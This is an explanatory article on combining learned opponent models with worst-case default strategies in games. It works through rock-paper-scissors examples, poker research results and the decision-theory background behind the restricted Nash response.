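# Combining a learned opponent model with a worst-case default strategy

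## What goes wrong when an agent trusts its model of an opponent?

An agent that meets the same opponent many times, or has records of its past play, can learn the opponent's habits and choose moves that exploit them. Researchers call this opponent modelling. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) define a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and predicts something about the other agent, such as its next action. An early example from game theory is fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player assumes that the other will keep choosing moves with the frequencies observed so far. Albrecht and Stone also list more recent uses, including automated negotiation, security systems and driverless cars.

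Another approach is to plan for the worst case. Chess programs long chose their moves by assuming a faultless opponent, which protects a program against strong play but makes no use of what is known about an opponent's mistakes. Much of the research on combining a learned model with this kind of worst-case default comes from poker, and it uses a few terms from game theory.

### Strategies and what they earn

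A payoff matrix lists what the agent receives for every pair of moves. In rock-paper-scissors, played for one unit a round, it looks like this, with the agent's moves in the rows and the opponent's in the columns:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move, such as playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

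Suppose the agent has watched its opponent and formed exactly that estimate as its learned model. A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. Here, the best response is to play paper every time, which earns 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−1) = 1/4 of a unit per round.

A maxmin strategy ignores the agent's estimate of the opponent. *Maxmin Strategies* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) defines it as the strategy that maximises a player's payoff when everyone else does whatever harms that player most. In a two-player zero-sum game, the amount it guarantees on average is the game value. In rock-paper-scissors, the maxmin strategy plays each move a third of the time and earns the game value, zero, on average against any opponent. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance (Karlin and Peres, 2015, *Game Theory, Alive*).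 In two-player zero-sum games, the maxmin strategy is also the agent's part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can profit by deviating alone. *Zero-Sum Games* (Endriss, 2024) gives this result as the minimax theorem. The result does not hold for games in general.

Two quantities measure how a strategy compares with this default. Its gain is its expected payoff against a particular opponent minus the game value; many papers call this exploitation. Always playing paper has a gain of 1/4 against the opponent in the example. Its exploitability is how far below the game value it falls against the opponent strategy that hurts it most. If v is the game value and u(σ, τ) is the expected payoff of strategy σ against opponent strategy τ, then

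exploitability(σ) = max over τ of [v − u(σ, τ)].

A player who always plays paper loses one unit per round to an opponent who switches to scissors, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε (epsilon).

In the example, the agent stands to win a quarter of a unit if the model is right and to lose up to a whole unit if it is wrong. But paper's expected payoff is the probability of rock minus the probability of scissors, so playing it stays profitable as long as the opponent plays rock more often than scissors, even if the model's estimates are otherwise poor. Misspecification, meaning any gap between the learned model and what the opponent does, causes a loss when the model gets such a preference backwards.

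Poker has several moves and hidden cards, so it needs a richer description, called an extensive-form game. This is a tree whose branches are the players' actions and chance events, with a payoff at the end of every path. A hand of poker, from the deal through the betting to the showdown, is one path. An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when it has to act. In Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, a player holding the queen does not know whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two situations form one information set. A strategy gives the probability of each action at every information set. To model an opponent, an agent has to estimate all of those probabilities, even though the opponent's choices depend on cards that the agent often never sees.

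### Two poker games

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Each player receives two private cards, and the dealer reveals five shared cards in stages. The players bet in four rounds, with at most four raises per round. The game has about 3.19 × 10^14 information sets.

Leduc hold'em is a small version of poker that Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, constructed for research and first presented in 2005. The deck has six cards, three ranks in two suits. Each player puts in one unit and receives one private card. There are two betting rounds, and a single shared card is dealt between them. Raises are 2 units in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two bets per round. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, give the game's size as 288 information sets, but *StratFormer* (2026) gives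 936. The larger figure counts the two suits separately, although they make no difference to play.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard algorithm for such games, computes an approximate Nash equilibrium by repeated self-play. At each information set, it shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more.

### The 2007 cross-table

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) tested how a best response performs against an opponent other than the one it was built for, using seven existing programs for heads-up limit hold'em. PsOpti4 and its later variant PsOpti6 approximated equilibrium play, as did three closely related programs, S1239, S1399 and S2298. The other two, A60 and A80, were failed attempts at exploitive play and had severe weaknesses.

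The researchers built a frequentist best response to each program. They had the program play, typically for 5 million hands, against an opponent that called and raised with equal probability, because this led the program into the widest range of betting situations. The full game was too large, so they grouped similar hands to make a smaller abstract game of about 6.45 billion states. They modeled the program by counting how often it took each action in each information set of the abstract game and turning the counts into probabilities. The model called by default where they had no observations. They then computed an exact best response to the model within the abstract game.

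Each response played all seven programs and CFR5, a near-equilibrium strategy that the team computed with CFR in the same abstract game. The results are in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, which is the bet size in the first two rounds. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

| Strategy | PsOpti4 | PsOpti6 | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | S2298 | CFR5 | Average |
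|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −163 | −227 | −231 | −106 | −85 | −144 | −210 | −129 |
| Response to PsOpti6 | −79 | 330 | −68 | −89 | −36 | −23 | −48 | −97 | −14 |
| Response to A60 | −442 | −499 | 2,170 | −701 | −359 | −305 | −377 | −620 | −142 |
| Response to A80 | −312 | −281 | −557 | 1,048 | −251 | −231 | −266 | −331 | −148 |
| Response to S1239 | −20 | 105 | −89 | −42 | 106 | 91 | −32 | −87 | 3 |
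| Response to S1399 | −43 | 38 | −48 | −77 | 75 | 118 | −46 | −109 | −11 |
| Response to S2298 | −39 | 51 | −50 | −26 | 42 | 50 | 33 | −41 | 2 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy CFR5 | 36 | 123 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 17 | 0 | 56 |

Every response beats the program it was built for, sometimes by more than expected. The response to PsOpti4 wins 137 millibets a hand against it, compared with a previous best of 75. But the responses do badly against other programs, losing 42 of the 49 such pairings. The response to A60 wins 2,170 millibets a hand against A60 but loses to every other program. It loses 701 to A80, which is nearly as bad as folding every hand. Every response built for another opponent loses to A60, even though A60 is a poor program.

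CFR5 does not lose to any opponent and has the highest average, 56. The comparison is fair because CFR5 and the responses come from the same abstract game and differ only in their objectives. But CFR5 wins only 93 against A60, about a twenty-third of the amount available.

The table allows a rough estimate of how sure an agent must be of its opponent's identity before it can expect to earn more from a best response than from CFR5. The best response to PsOpti4 earns 101 more than CFR5 against PsOpti4, but about 225 less on average against the other seven opponents. If those seven are equally likely, the agent needs to be about 69 per cent sure that it faces PsOpti4. The same calculation for A60 gives only 20 per cent, because the gain from a correct identification is much larger. How far an agent should trust its model therefore depends on the possible gains and losses as well as on the model's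 accuracy.

The table's S1239 and S1399 strategies came from the same method and the same abstract game, and differ only in how long the computation ran. Against S1239, the response built for it wins 106, while the response built for S1399 wins 75, so a very small change in the opponent reduced the winnings by about 30 per cent. Johanson and colleagues took this as further evidence that best responses are brittle.

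CFR5's unbeaten record in a field of eight does not rule out large weaknesses that none of the eight exploited. In 2007 nobody could compute exploitability in the full game; a practical method arrived in 2011. Bowling and colleagues later examined older programs and found that Hyperborean 2007, a CFR-based program from the same university, lost only 27 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a near-perfect opponent (a big blind equals a small bet). Against its worst-case opponent, it would have lost 298 thousandths per hand.

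The near-perfect opponent was Cepheus, which the same group used to essentially solve the game. They first announced the result in January 2015. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so low that someone who played perfectly against it for twelve hours a day over seventy years could not be confident of showing that it was beatable.

Best responses are still brittle, even though equilibrium programs have improved. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten adaptive methods on Leduc hold'em, where exploitability could be computed exactly. The plain best response earned the most against weak opponents, 0.1102 more than the equilibrium strategy. Against its worst opponent, it earned 0.1846 less than the equilibrium strategy did, the largest shortfall of the ten, and its exploitability was almost ten times as high.

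### Four ways for a model to be wrong

The 2007 models were built from plenty of data about the wrong opponent. A deployed agent can also go wrong in other ways, which need different remedies.

The simplest problem is that the agent has seen too little of the opponent's play. Playing five million hands at 200 an hour would take 25,000 hours, and few human opponents would keep up that pace. Southey and colleagues expected no more than two or three hundred hands against a person, and many of those end in a fold, which leaves the opponent's cards hidden. In full Texas hold'em, an agent will practically never see the same information set twice. More observations help with this problem, at least in principle.

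An opponent model can belong to the wrong class, so that no setting of its parameters describes the opponent. Albrecht and Stone list several assumptions that can cause this. For instance, a modeller may assume that the other agent never randomises, or may not know which features of the situation it responds to. Hidden information makes modelling harder. In a one-shot matrix game, simple counts of an opponent's actions converge on its strategy if that strategy never changes, but *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) argues that existing methods fail to model even unchanging opponents accurately in small games with hidden information.

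Southey and colleagues found that Vexbot, a program that modelled its opponents by frequency counts, could predict that an opponent would always show a winning hand, which no strategy can achieve. Vexbot then folded so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected the prediction. The researchers' own Bayesian method, which compared 1,000 candidate strategies sampled in advance, had a less obvious version of the problem. Against an equilibrium player, whose strategy was almost certainly not in the sample, it settled on a single candidate in fewer than 20 hands, only because that candidate fitted better than the other 999.

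An opponent may also change strategy. The Bayesian method assumed a stationary opponent, which Southey and colleagues themselves called unrealistic. After a change, a long record misleads the agent because the old observations outweigh the new ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on Leduc hold'em, the plain best response needed 44.6 hands on average after a shift before it was reliably ahead of the equilibrium strategy again. Their own controller, which checks for shifts and limits its total departure from equilibrium, needed 8.9.

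Finally, the opponent may mislead the agent on purpose. A rock-paper-scissors player who knows that the other side keeps counts can play rock while the stakes are low and scissors once they rise. An accidental change in play may or may not hurt the agent, but a deceiver picks the most damaging change, so the agent could lose the full exploitability of its response. The 2007 table understates this danger because none of the eight opponents was trying to punish the strategy it faced. Hu and colleagues tested a bait-and-switch opponent, and a method based on simple counts took 41.7 hands to recover from the switch. But they fixed the moment of the switch in advance, and a real adversary would choose it. Southey and colleagues had put off the problem of opponents that learn, which they considered too difficult even in very small games.

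During a match, an agent often cannot tell whether it is making any of these errors, or which ones. It could always play CFR5 and win 93 millibets a hand from an opponent who would have given up 2,170. It could also trust the model partially. Johanson and colleagues proposed one such strategy, the restricted Nash response, designed for an opponent who follows the model only part of the time. What other options lie between full trust in a model and none, and how much does an agent lose with each step towards trust when the model is wrong?

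## How can the model's best response be combined with a worst-case strategy?

An agent can choose at random between its best response and its default. It can also look for the most profitable strategy that keeps its exploitability under a set limit. Or it can compute a restricted Nash response by planning against a hypothetical opponent who follows the model only part of the time. The agent can earn very different amounts with these methods at the same exploitability.

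Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to compare them by hand. The model is the same as before: half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x, y and z. Then

gain against the model = (y − z)/4

exploitability = the largest of z − y, x − z and y − x.

The three differences are the agent's average losses to an opponent who always plays rock, paper or scissors respectively.

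### Tossing a coin

For each round, the agent plays the best response with probability q and the default otherwise. Its expected gain is the weighted average of the two strategies' gains. Its exploitability is at most q times that of the best response, because the default earns at least the game value on average against any opponent.

In the example, an agent that plays the best response one time in three gains 1/12 and has an exploitability of 1/3. Overall, it plays paper 5/9 of the time and rock and scissors 2/9 each.

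In a game with several moves, such as poker, the player must toss once and follow the chosen strategy for the whole hand. Tossing again at every decision would give a different strategy, and the simple averages would no longer hold in general. Johanson and colleagues give a formula that turns the once-per-hand mixture into a single strategy. At each information set, it weights the two strategies' choices by how likely each strategy was to get there.

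*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) combines the best response and the default strategy at every decision, and gives the exploitability of the mix as exactly the weighted average of the two strategies' exploitabilities. That average is only an upper limit, even when a single toss decides which strategy to play for the whole hand, because an opponent who sets out to punish the best response may make mistakes that the default profits from.

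The coin flip takes little compute, but whenever it selects the best response, the agent plays that response with all its weaknesses. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested such a mixture in Leduc hold'em and found that its exploitability was more than thirteen times the safety budget.

### Capping the loss

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed choosing from a much larger set of strategies. The agent first computes the game value v and picks a safety budget ε. It then considers every ε-safe strategy, a set that McCracken and Bowling call SAFE(ε). From this set, it plays the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the model:

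σ_ε = argmax over σ in SAFE(ε) of u(σ, m),

where m is the model. This is the ε-safe best response. With ε = 0, the agent can choose only among maxmin strategies. With a large enough ε, every strategy qualifies and the agent plays an ordinary best response.

In a matrix game, the agent can test whether a strategy is in the set by checking it against each opponent move. A mixed opponent strategy averages those results, so its result cannot be worse for the agent than that of the worst single move. Each check is a linear inequality, and the agent can solve the problem by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

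In rock-paper-scissors, the constraints that matter are x − z ≤ ε and y − x ≤ ε. Adding them gives y − z ≤ 2ε, so the gain cannot exceed ε/2. The strategy (1/3, 1/3 + ε, 1/3 − ε) achieves this gain until ε = 1/3, where the probability of scissors reaches zero. Beyond that, the agent can gain more only by moving probability from rock to paper. The best strategy is then ((1 − ε)/2, (1 + ε)/2, 0), with a gain of (1 + ε)/8.

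| Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Default (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip (2/9, 5/9, 2/9) | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| ε-safe best response (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Best response (0, 1, 0) | 1/4 | 1 |

The ε-safe best response gains twice as much as the coin flip for the same exploitability. The coin flip plays more paper by cutting rock and scissors equally. The ε-safe best response cuts only scissors, the worst move against the model, and keeps all its rock because rock beats the scissors an opponent would use to punish paper. It achieves two thirds of the best response's gain with one third of its exploitability.

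McCracken and Bowling compared the two approaches using 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors programming competition. One version used each program's predictions to guide an ε-safe strategy, and the other used an algorithm called Hedge to set the odds of following the program or playing at random. The ε-safe version scored significantly higher for 16 of the programs, and Hedge for one. Hedge also significantly reduced the scores of five of the stronger programs. Both methods adjusted their settings during play, so the comparison also reflects how well they made those adjustments.

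### Why the floor does not depend on the model

Every strategy in SAFE(ε) earns at least v − ε against every opponent, and the set does not depend on the model. The model only affects which strategy in the set the agent plays, so a bad model can lead to a poor choice but cannot push the agent's guaranteed earnings below v − ε.

Suppose the opponent in the example really plays scissors every time. The agent, playing (1/3, 2/3, 0), loses a third of a unit per round on average. This loss is within the budget, even though the model could hardly be more misleading. An adversary who wrote the model could steer the agent to the worst strategy in the set but couldn't add strategies to it, so the loss would still be within the budget.

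The floor applies to the average payoff, so the agent can still lose a whole unit in a single round. The floor also holds only if the agent knows the payoffs and computes the worst case correctly. And because the floor is ε below the game value, an agent with a bad model can do worse than if it had played the default.

Capping the loss directly is harder in large games. Johanson and colleagues considered the 2004 method computationally infeasible even for moderately sized games and noted that it had been used only for rock-paper-scissors.

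### Planning for an opponent who sometimes follows the model

Johanson and colleagues avoided this difficulty by changing the game instead of restricting the agent's strategies. In their example, the opponent is a program that its designer has improved since the agent last played it. The agent might expect the new version to play 75 per cent of hands as the old one did. It has no information about the other 25 per cent, so it prepares for the worst possible play in those hands.

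The altered game adds a chance move before the hand begins. With probability p, the opponent has to follow the model for the whole hand; otherwise, it can play however it likes. Milec and colleagues describe this as two copies of the game tree, one for each outcome. The agent does not see the outcome, so each of its information sets includes situations from both copies. It therefore has to use the same strategy in both, one that exploits the model while protecting against an opponent that plays freely.

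The agent then computes an equilibrium of the altered game, and its own part of that equilibrium is the restricted Nash response. The free opponent plays whatever hurts the agent most, so the agent's strategy σ maximises

p × u(σ, m) + (1 − p) × [lowest payoff of σ against any opponent].

Subtracting the game value turns this into

p × gain(σ) − (1 − p) × exploitability(σ),

where the gain is against the model. The coin-flip method randomises between two strategies when the agent plays. Here the chance move exists only in the calculation, and the agent comes away with one strategy that takes both possibilities into account.

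An existing equilibrium solver needs only small changes to do this. Johanson's (2007) master's thesis, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, which is behind much of this work, describes a version of CFR in which the agent learns by playing against both a fixed copy of the model and an opponent that is learning to beat the agent. The parameter p sets the weight of each. Computing responses for both seats at the poker table took about three times as long as computing an ordinary equilibrium. The hold'em strategies took less than a day to compute on the hardware of the time.

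### What p does in rock-paper-scissors

The table shows the value of the restricted Nash objective for three strategies.

| p | Default | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | Always paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.083 | −0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.042 | −0.063 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.142 | 0.188 |

When p is below 2/3, the agent plays the default, because the free opponent can play enough paper and scissors to offset the model's preference for rock. At p = 1/2, it can play rock with probability 1/6 and paper and scissors with probability 5/12 each. Averaged over the chance move, the agent then faces each move a third of the time and has nothing to exploit.

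When p exceeds 2/3, the model alone produces rock in more than a third of all rounds, and the free opponent can no longer offset this by playing other moves. The agent then switches to (1/3, 2/3, 0) until p reaches 8/9. Beyond that, the free opponent appears too rarely to make rock worth playing, so the agent always plays paper.

The strategy therefore changes in jumps as p rises. Raising p from 0 to 0.66 has no effect, but raising it from 0.88 to 0.89 triples the exploitability, from 1/3 to 1. Between one of these strategies and the next, the best available gain rises in a straight line with exploitability, so one of the two beats everything in between unless they tie. They tie when p = 1/(1 + s), where s is the extra gain per unit of extra exploitability. Here s is 1/2 on the first stretch and 1/8 on the second, so the jumps come at p = 2/3 and p = 8/9. Larger games can have many more of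 these strategies, so the jumps may be too small to notice.

### The link between the two methods

Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any p above 0, every restricted Nash response is also an ε-safe best response for some ε. Their proof uses the free opponent's equilibrium strategy, but a shorter proof follows from the objective above.

Let σ be a restricted Nash response for some p between 0 and 1, and let ε be its exploitability. Let σ′ be any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε. Since σ maximises the objective,

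p × gain(σ) − (1 − p) × ε ≥ p × gain(σ′) − (1 − p) × exploitability(σ′).

The exploitability of σ′ is at most ε, so the right-hand side is at least p × gain(σ′) − (1 − p) × ε. Cancelling the matching terms and dividing by p gives gain(σ) ≥ gain(σ′), so no strategy at least as safe as σ earns more against the model. When p = 1, σ is an ordinary best response, and the result holds with ε set to the exploitability of that response.

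The theorem leaves out p = 0 because the agent then ignores the model. If the game has several maxmin strategies, the agent may pick one that does badly against the model. Even a very small positive p breaks the tie. Similarly, a p just below 1 selects the least exploitable of several equally good best responses.

Solvers for large games find only approximate equilibria, but the argument still holds when the errors are small. If the computed strategy is within δ of the maximum objective, its gain is within δ/p of the largest gain possible at its level of exploitability.

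An agent can also start from a safety budget and look for a p that matches it, but sometimes no single p is enough to determine the strategy. With a budget of 1/2 in rock-paper-scissors, the ε-safe best response is (1/4, 3/4, 0), which gains 3/16. This strategy is optimal in the altered game only at p = 8/9, where it ties with two corners, (1/3, 2/3, 0) and always playing paper. A solver could return any of the tied strategies. The agent can get the one it wants by playing (1/3, 2/3, 0) three quarters of the time and pure paper the rest. Mixing loses no value in the altered game because both corners are optimal for the same p. It is necessary whenever the budget falls strictly between the exploitabilities of two neighbouring corners.

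### How much exploitability a given p allows

The objective also limits the exploitability of a restricted Nash response. The default has zero exploitability and never has a negative gain, so its objective is at least zero. The restricted Nash response must do at least as well:

p × gain(σ) − (1 − p) × exploitability(σ) ≥ 0.

Rearranging gives

exploitability(σ) ≤ p/(1 − p) × gain(σ).

The multiplier is 1 when p = 0.5, 3 when p = 0.75, 9 when p = 0.9 and 99 when p = 0.99. At p = 1 there is no limit. In rock-paper-scissors, the bound is exact for (1/3, 2/3, 0) at p = 2/3, where it gives 2 × 1/6 = 1/3, and looser at higher values of p.

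The formula uses the gain predicted by the model, which may be wrong. Suppose the opponent has played rock in all three rounds so far, and the agent's model has the opponent always playing rock. The predicted gain is now y − z, four times as large as before. At p = 0.7, the agent plays pure paper, with an exploitability of 1. With the original model and the same p, it would have played (1/3, 2/3, 0), with an exploitability of 1/3. An exaggerated model can therefore expose the agent to larger losses at the same p.

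An agent that needs a fixed floor should therefore set ε and search for a suitable p, as Johanson did for hold'em. His thesis slides describe p as either how much the agent cares about exploiting the model or how confident it is that the opponent will follow the model.

### The trade-off in hold'em

Johanson and colleagues measured the trade-off for two of the programs from the 2007 cross-table, PsOpti4 and A80. For each, they computed restricted Nash responses with p ranging from 0 to 1, then plotted how much each response gained against the model and how exploitable it was, both within the abstract game. At p = 1, the responses were exploitable for thousands of millibets per hand, far more than a player would lose by folding every hand.

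The curves rise steeply, then flatten. Near the default, a small increase in exploitability brings a large gain. Near the best response, the agent can become much less exploitable by giving up a little gain. Johanson points to the difference between p = 1 and p = 0.99 against PsOpti4, and between p = 1 and p = 0.95 against A80.

Some of this shape is guaranteed, because an agent can always toss a coin between two strategies on the curve. The mixture earns the average of their gains, and its exploitability is at most the average of theirs. The best achievable curve can therefore never dip below a straight line between two of its points. The experiment also shows how far the curve rises above the line between the default and the best response. Johanson drew that line for PsOpti4 to represent the coin-flip method, and the restricted Nash responses earned more at every level of exploitability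 between the two ends.

Li and Huang found a similarly shaped curve in Leduc hold'em. Against an opponent with strong but widely spread deviations from equilibrium, a response with p = 0.5 kept 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability. The curve varied considerably between opponents, so these percentages are not a general rule for setting p.

For the full game, Johanson and colleagues chose a separate p for each of the seven programs, aiming for an exploitability close to 100 millibets per hand in the abstract game. They then repeated the cross-table. The results below are in millibets per hand, and the last three columns are averages of the individual results.

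| Intended opponent | Best response against it | Restricted Nash response against it | CFR5 against it | Best response, other seven | Restricted Nash response, other seven | CFR5, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −167 | 37 | 59 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −63 | 32 | 46 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −472 | 7 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −318 | 11 | 58 |
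| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | −11 | 52 | 54 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −30 | 50 | 54 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | −2 | 57 | 62 |

Every restricted Nash response beats its intended opponent by more than CFR5 does. Against the other programs, they lose 12 of 49 pairings, while the best responses lose 42. Seven of the 12 losses are to CFR5. The largest of the 12 is 45 millibets a hand, compared with 701 for the best responses.

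The restricted Nash responses give up the most against the weakest programs. The responses to A60 and A80 keep little more than a quarter of the best response's winnings, because fully exploiting these programs requires a strategy that is itself exploitable for far more than 100 millibets. Against the three S programs, the restricted Nash responses give up almost nothing. The response to S1239 even wins slightly more than the best response, which is possible because the best response is optimal only against the model in the abstract game. These responses are also less sensitive to small errors. Using the response built for S1399 against S1239 reduces winnings by 6 millibets a hand, compared with 31 for the same mix-up between best responses.

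An agent therefore needs less certainty about its opponent to expect to do better than CFR5. By the same rough calculation as before, the required certainty falls from 69 to 31 per cent for PsOpti4 and from 20 to 8 per cent for A60.

### Choosing between responses during a match

An agent may have models of several possible opponents without knowing which one it faces. Johanson and colleagues tested this case by building responses to PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298 and using the UCB1 algorithm to choose among them during play. UCB1 favours responses with high average results so far but gives a bonus to those it has seldom used.

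A team of best responses and a team of restricted Nash responses each played 50 matches of 1,000 hands against every opponent, in a duplicate format designed to reduce the effect of luck. The opponents were the four programs that the responses were built for, plus BluffBot and Monash, two independently developed programs that had come second and third in an event at the 2006 computer poker competition.

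A thousand hands is little time to find the best expert. According to the thesis, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about six small bets. The average over 1,000 hands would have a standard error of about 190 millibets, which is larger than most of the differences UCB1 had to detect. Johanson instead gave UCB1 an estimate that adjusts for the luck of the cards whenever a hand reaches a showdown. This estimate is less noisy, but it can be biased in favour of some strategies.

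Against the four familiar programs, the best-response team had the highest average, followed by the restricted Nash team and then CFR5. But the best-response team's lead came entirely from its results against A80. It did worse than CFR5 against the other three programs, even though it had the right response to each, because UCB1 had to try the wrong experts to find the right one, and those experts lost heavily. The restricted Nash team won less from A80 but did about as well as CFR5 against the other three, because its wrong experts lost little.

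Against BluffBot and Monash, the restricted Nash team did best and the best-response team did worst, although it still won. None of the experts was built for these opponents. Johanson suggested that restricted Nash responses exploit more general weaknesses, which unrelated programs are more likely to share. This is plausible because a response that must also withstand a free opponent cannot rely on small quirks of the model. But the evidence comes from only two programs, both from the same 2006 competition.

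## What does the confidence weight mean?

A restricted Nash response maximises p times the expected payoff against the model plus 1 − p times the worst possible payoff. Johanson describes p both as the desire to exploit the opponent and as confidence in the model, but these are different. Statisticians and economists had studied this kind of trade-off for decades before anyone applied it to poker, and their work gives p a more exact meaning.

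### From statistics to betting on urns

A statistician choosing a procedure, such as a way of estimating an average from noisy data, faces much the same problem as the agent. A procedure's risk is its expected loss, which depends on unknown facts about the world. The statistician can minimise the largest possible risk, or guess how likely the possibilities are and minimise the average risk under that guess, called a prior.

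Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise. They considered only procedures whose maximum risk is within a set amount of the lowest achievable maximum, and chose the one with the lowest average risk under a prior suggested by experience. If payoffs replace losses and the learned model replaces the prior, this is the ε-safe best response that McCracken and Bowling proposed for games in 2004. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, use the same idea to make a denoising method less sensitive to the initial prior.

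Ellsberg (1961) used the weighted sum in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* to explain how people choose when they distrust their own estimates, and credited Hodges and Lehmann with the underlying idea. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and a winning bet pays $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

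Ellsberg suggested that such people rank each bet by the index

p × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1 − p) × (lowest expected payoff under any reasonable estimate),

where p is their confidence in the best estimate. With $100 worth 6 units and a best estimate of 30 balls of each colour, the index gives these values:

| Bet | Best estimate | Worst reasonable estimate | Index at p = 1/4 | Index at p = 3/4 |
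|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The index reproduces the common choices at both values of p, but the differences shrink as confidence rises.

Ellsberg argued that this confidence is a judgement of how much the evidence behind an estimate is worth, not another probability. The estimate should already include whatever a person knows about how likely the events are. Confidence can be low despite plenty of data if the data are unreliable or conflicting. He gave the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent as one example of an ambiguous matter. He answered the complaint that the index counts bad outcomes twice, once in the estimate and again in the minimum, by saying that the rule favours actions whose expected payoff depends little on which reasonable estimate is correct, without giving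 up too much under the best estimate.

Ellsberg takes the minimum over only the estimates that a person finds reasonable, whereas the restricted Nash response takes it over every strategy the opponent could play.

### Which opponents does p cover?

Robust statistics has a standard way to describe an only partly trustworthy prior. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, consider every distribution of the form (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where π₀ is the original prior, q is a "contamination" and ε is the amount of error considered possible. This ε equals 1 − p in the game notation and is unrelated to the safety budget.

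If the contamination can be any strategy at all, the corresponding set of opponents is

C(p) = all strategies of the form p × m + (1 − p) × τ,

where m is the model and τ is any opponent strategy. The agent's expected payoff against a mixture is the weighted average of its payoffs against the parts:

u(σ, p × m + (1 − p) × τ) = p × u(σ, m) + (1 − p) × u(σ, τ).

Only the last term depends on τ. The agent's lowest payoff against the whole set is therefore p × u(σ, m) plus 1 − p times its lowest payoff against any opponent. A restricted Nash response maximises this quantity, so it is a maxmin strategy against a limited set of opponents. The set contains every opponent at p = 0 and only the model at p = 1.

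In a one-move game, the opponent belongs to C(p) if it plays every move at least p times as often as the model predicts. It doesn't have to toss a coin or know that the model exists. Suppose the model again predicts that a rock-paper-scissors player will choose rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time, and the player's true probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Rock is the only move the player makes less often than predicted, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the player is in C(p) for any p up to 0.8.

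In a game with several moves, the same test applies to the probability of each complete sequence of the opponent's own actions, so errors multiply. If an opponent takes the predicted action only 90 per cent as often as expected at each of four decisions, the ratio for the sequence is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal article 1989) gives a general justification for planning against a set of probabilities. It lists conditions that a person's preferences might satisfy. Several are standard, such as ranking all options consistently. A less common one is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either, because the mixture can hedge. Another allows a person's ranking of two options to change when both are mixed with a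 third, unless the third has the same value whatever happens.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when the person maximises the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. C(p) is such a set, so the preferences of an agent that plays restricted Nash responses meet the conditions. But this is true for every p from 0 to 1, so the theorem does not help the agent choose p.

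### The break-even point

In a two-player zero-sum game, the default earns at least the game value against every opponent, including those in C(p). The restricted Nash response has the highest guaranteed payoff against that set. **It therefore earns at least the game value on average if the opponent follows the model with probability at least p.** An opponent who follows the model more often than p is also in C(p), because the extra rounds count as part of its free play.

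A strategy can also break even at a lower probability than the p used to compute it. Let G be the strategy's gain against the model and E its exploitability. If the opponent follows the model with probability r and otherwise does as much damage as possible, the agent's gain is r × G − (1 − r) × E. This is zero when

r = E/(G + E).

In rock-paper-scissors, (1/3, 2/3, 0) breaks even at r = 2/3, the same value of p at which the agent starts to play it. Always playing paper breaks even at r = 0.8, but the agent does not switch to it until p reaches 8/9. When r is between 0.8 and 8/9, both strategies gain, but (1/3, 2/3, 0) gains more. At r = 0.85, for example, paper gains 0.063 and (1/3, 2/3, 0) gains 0.092.

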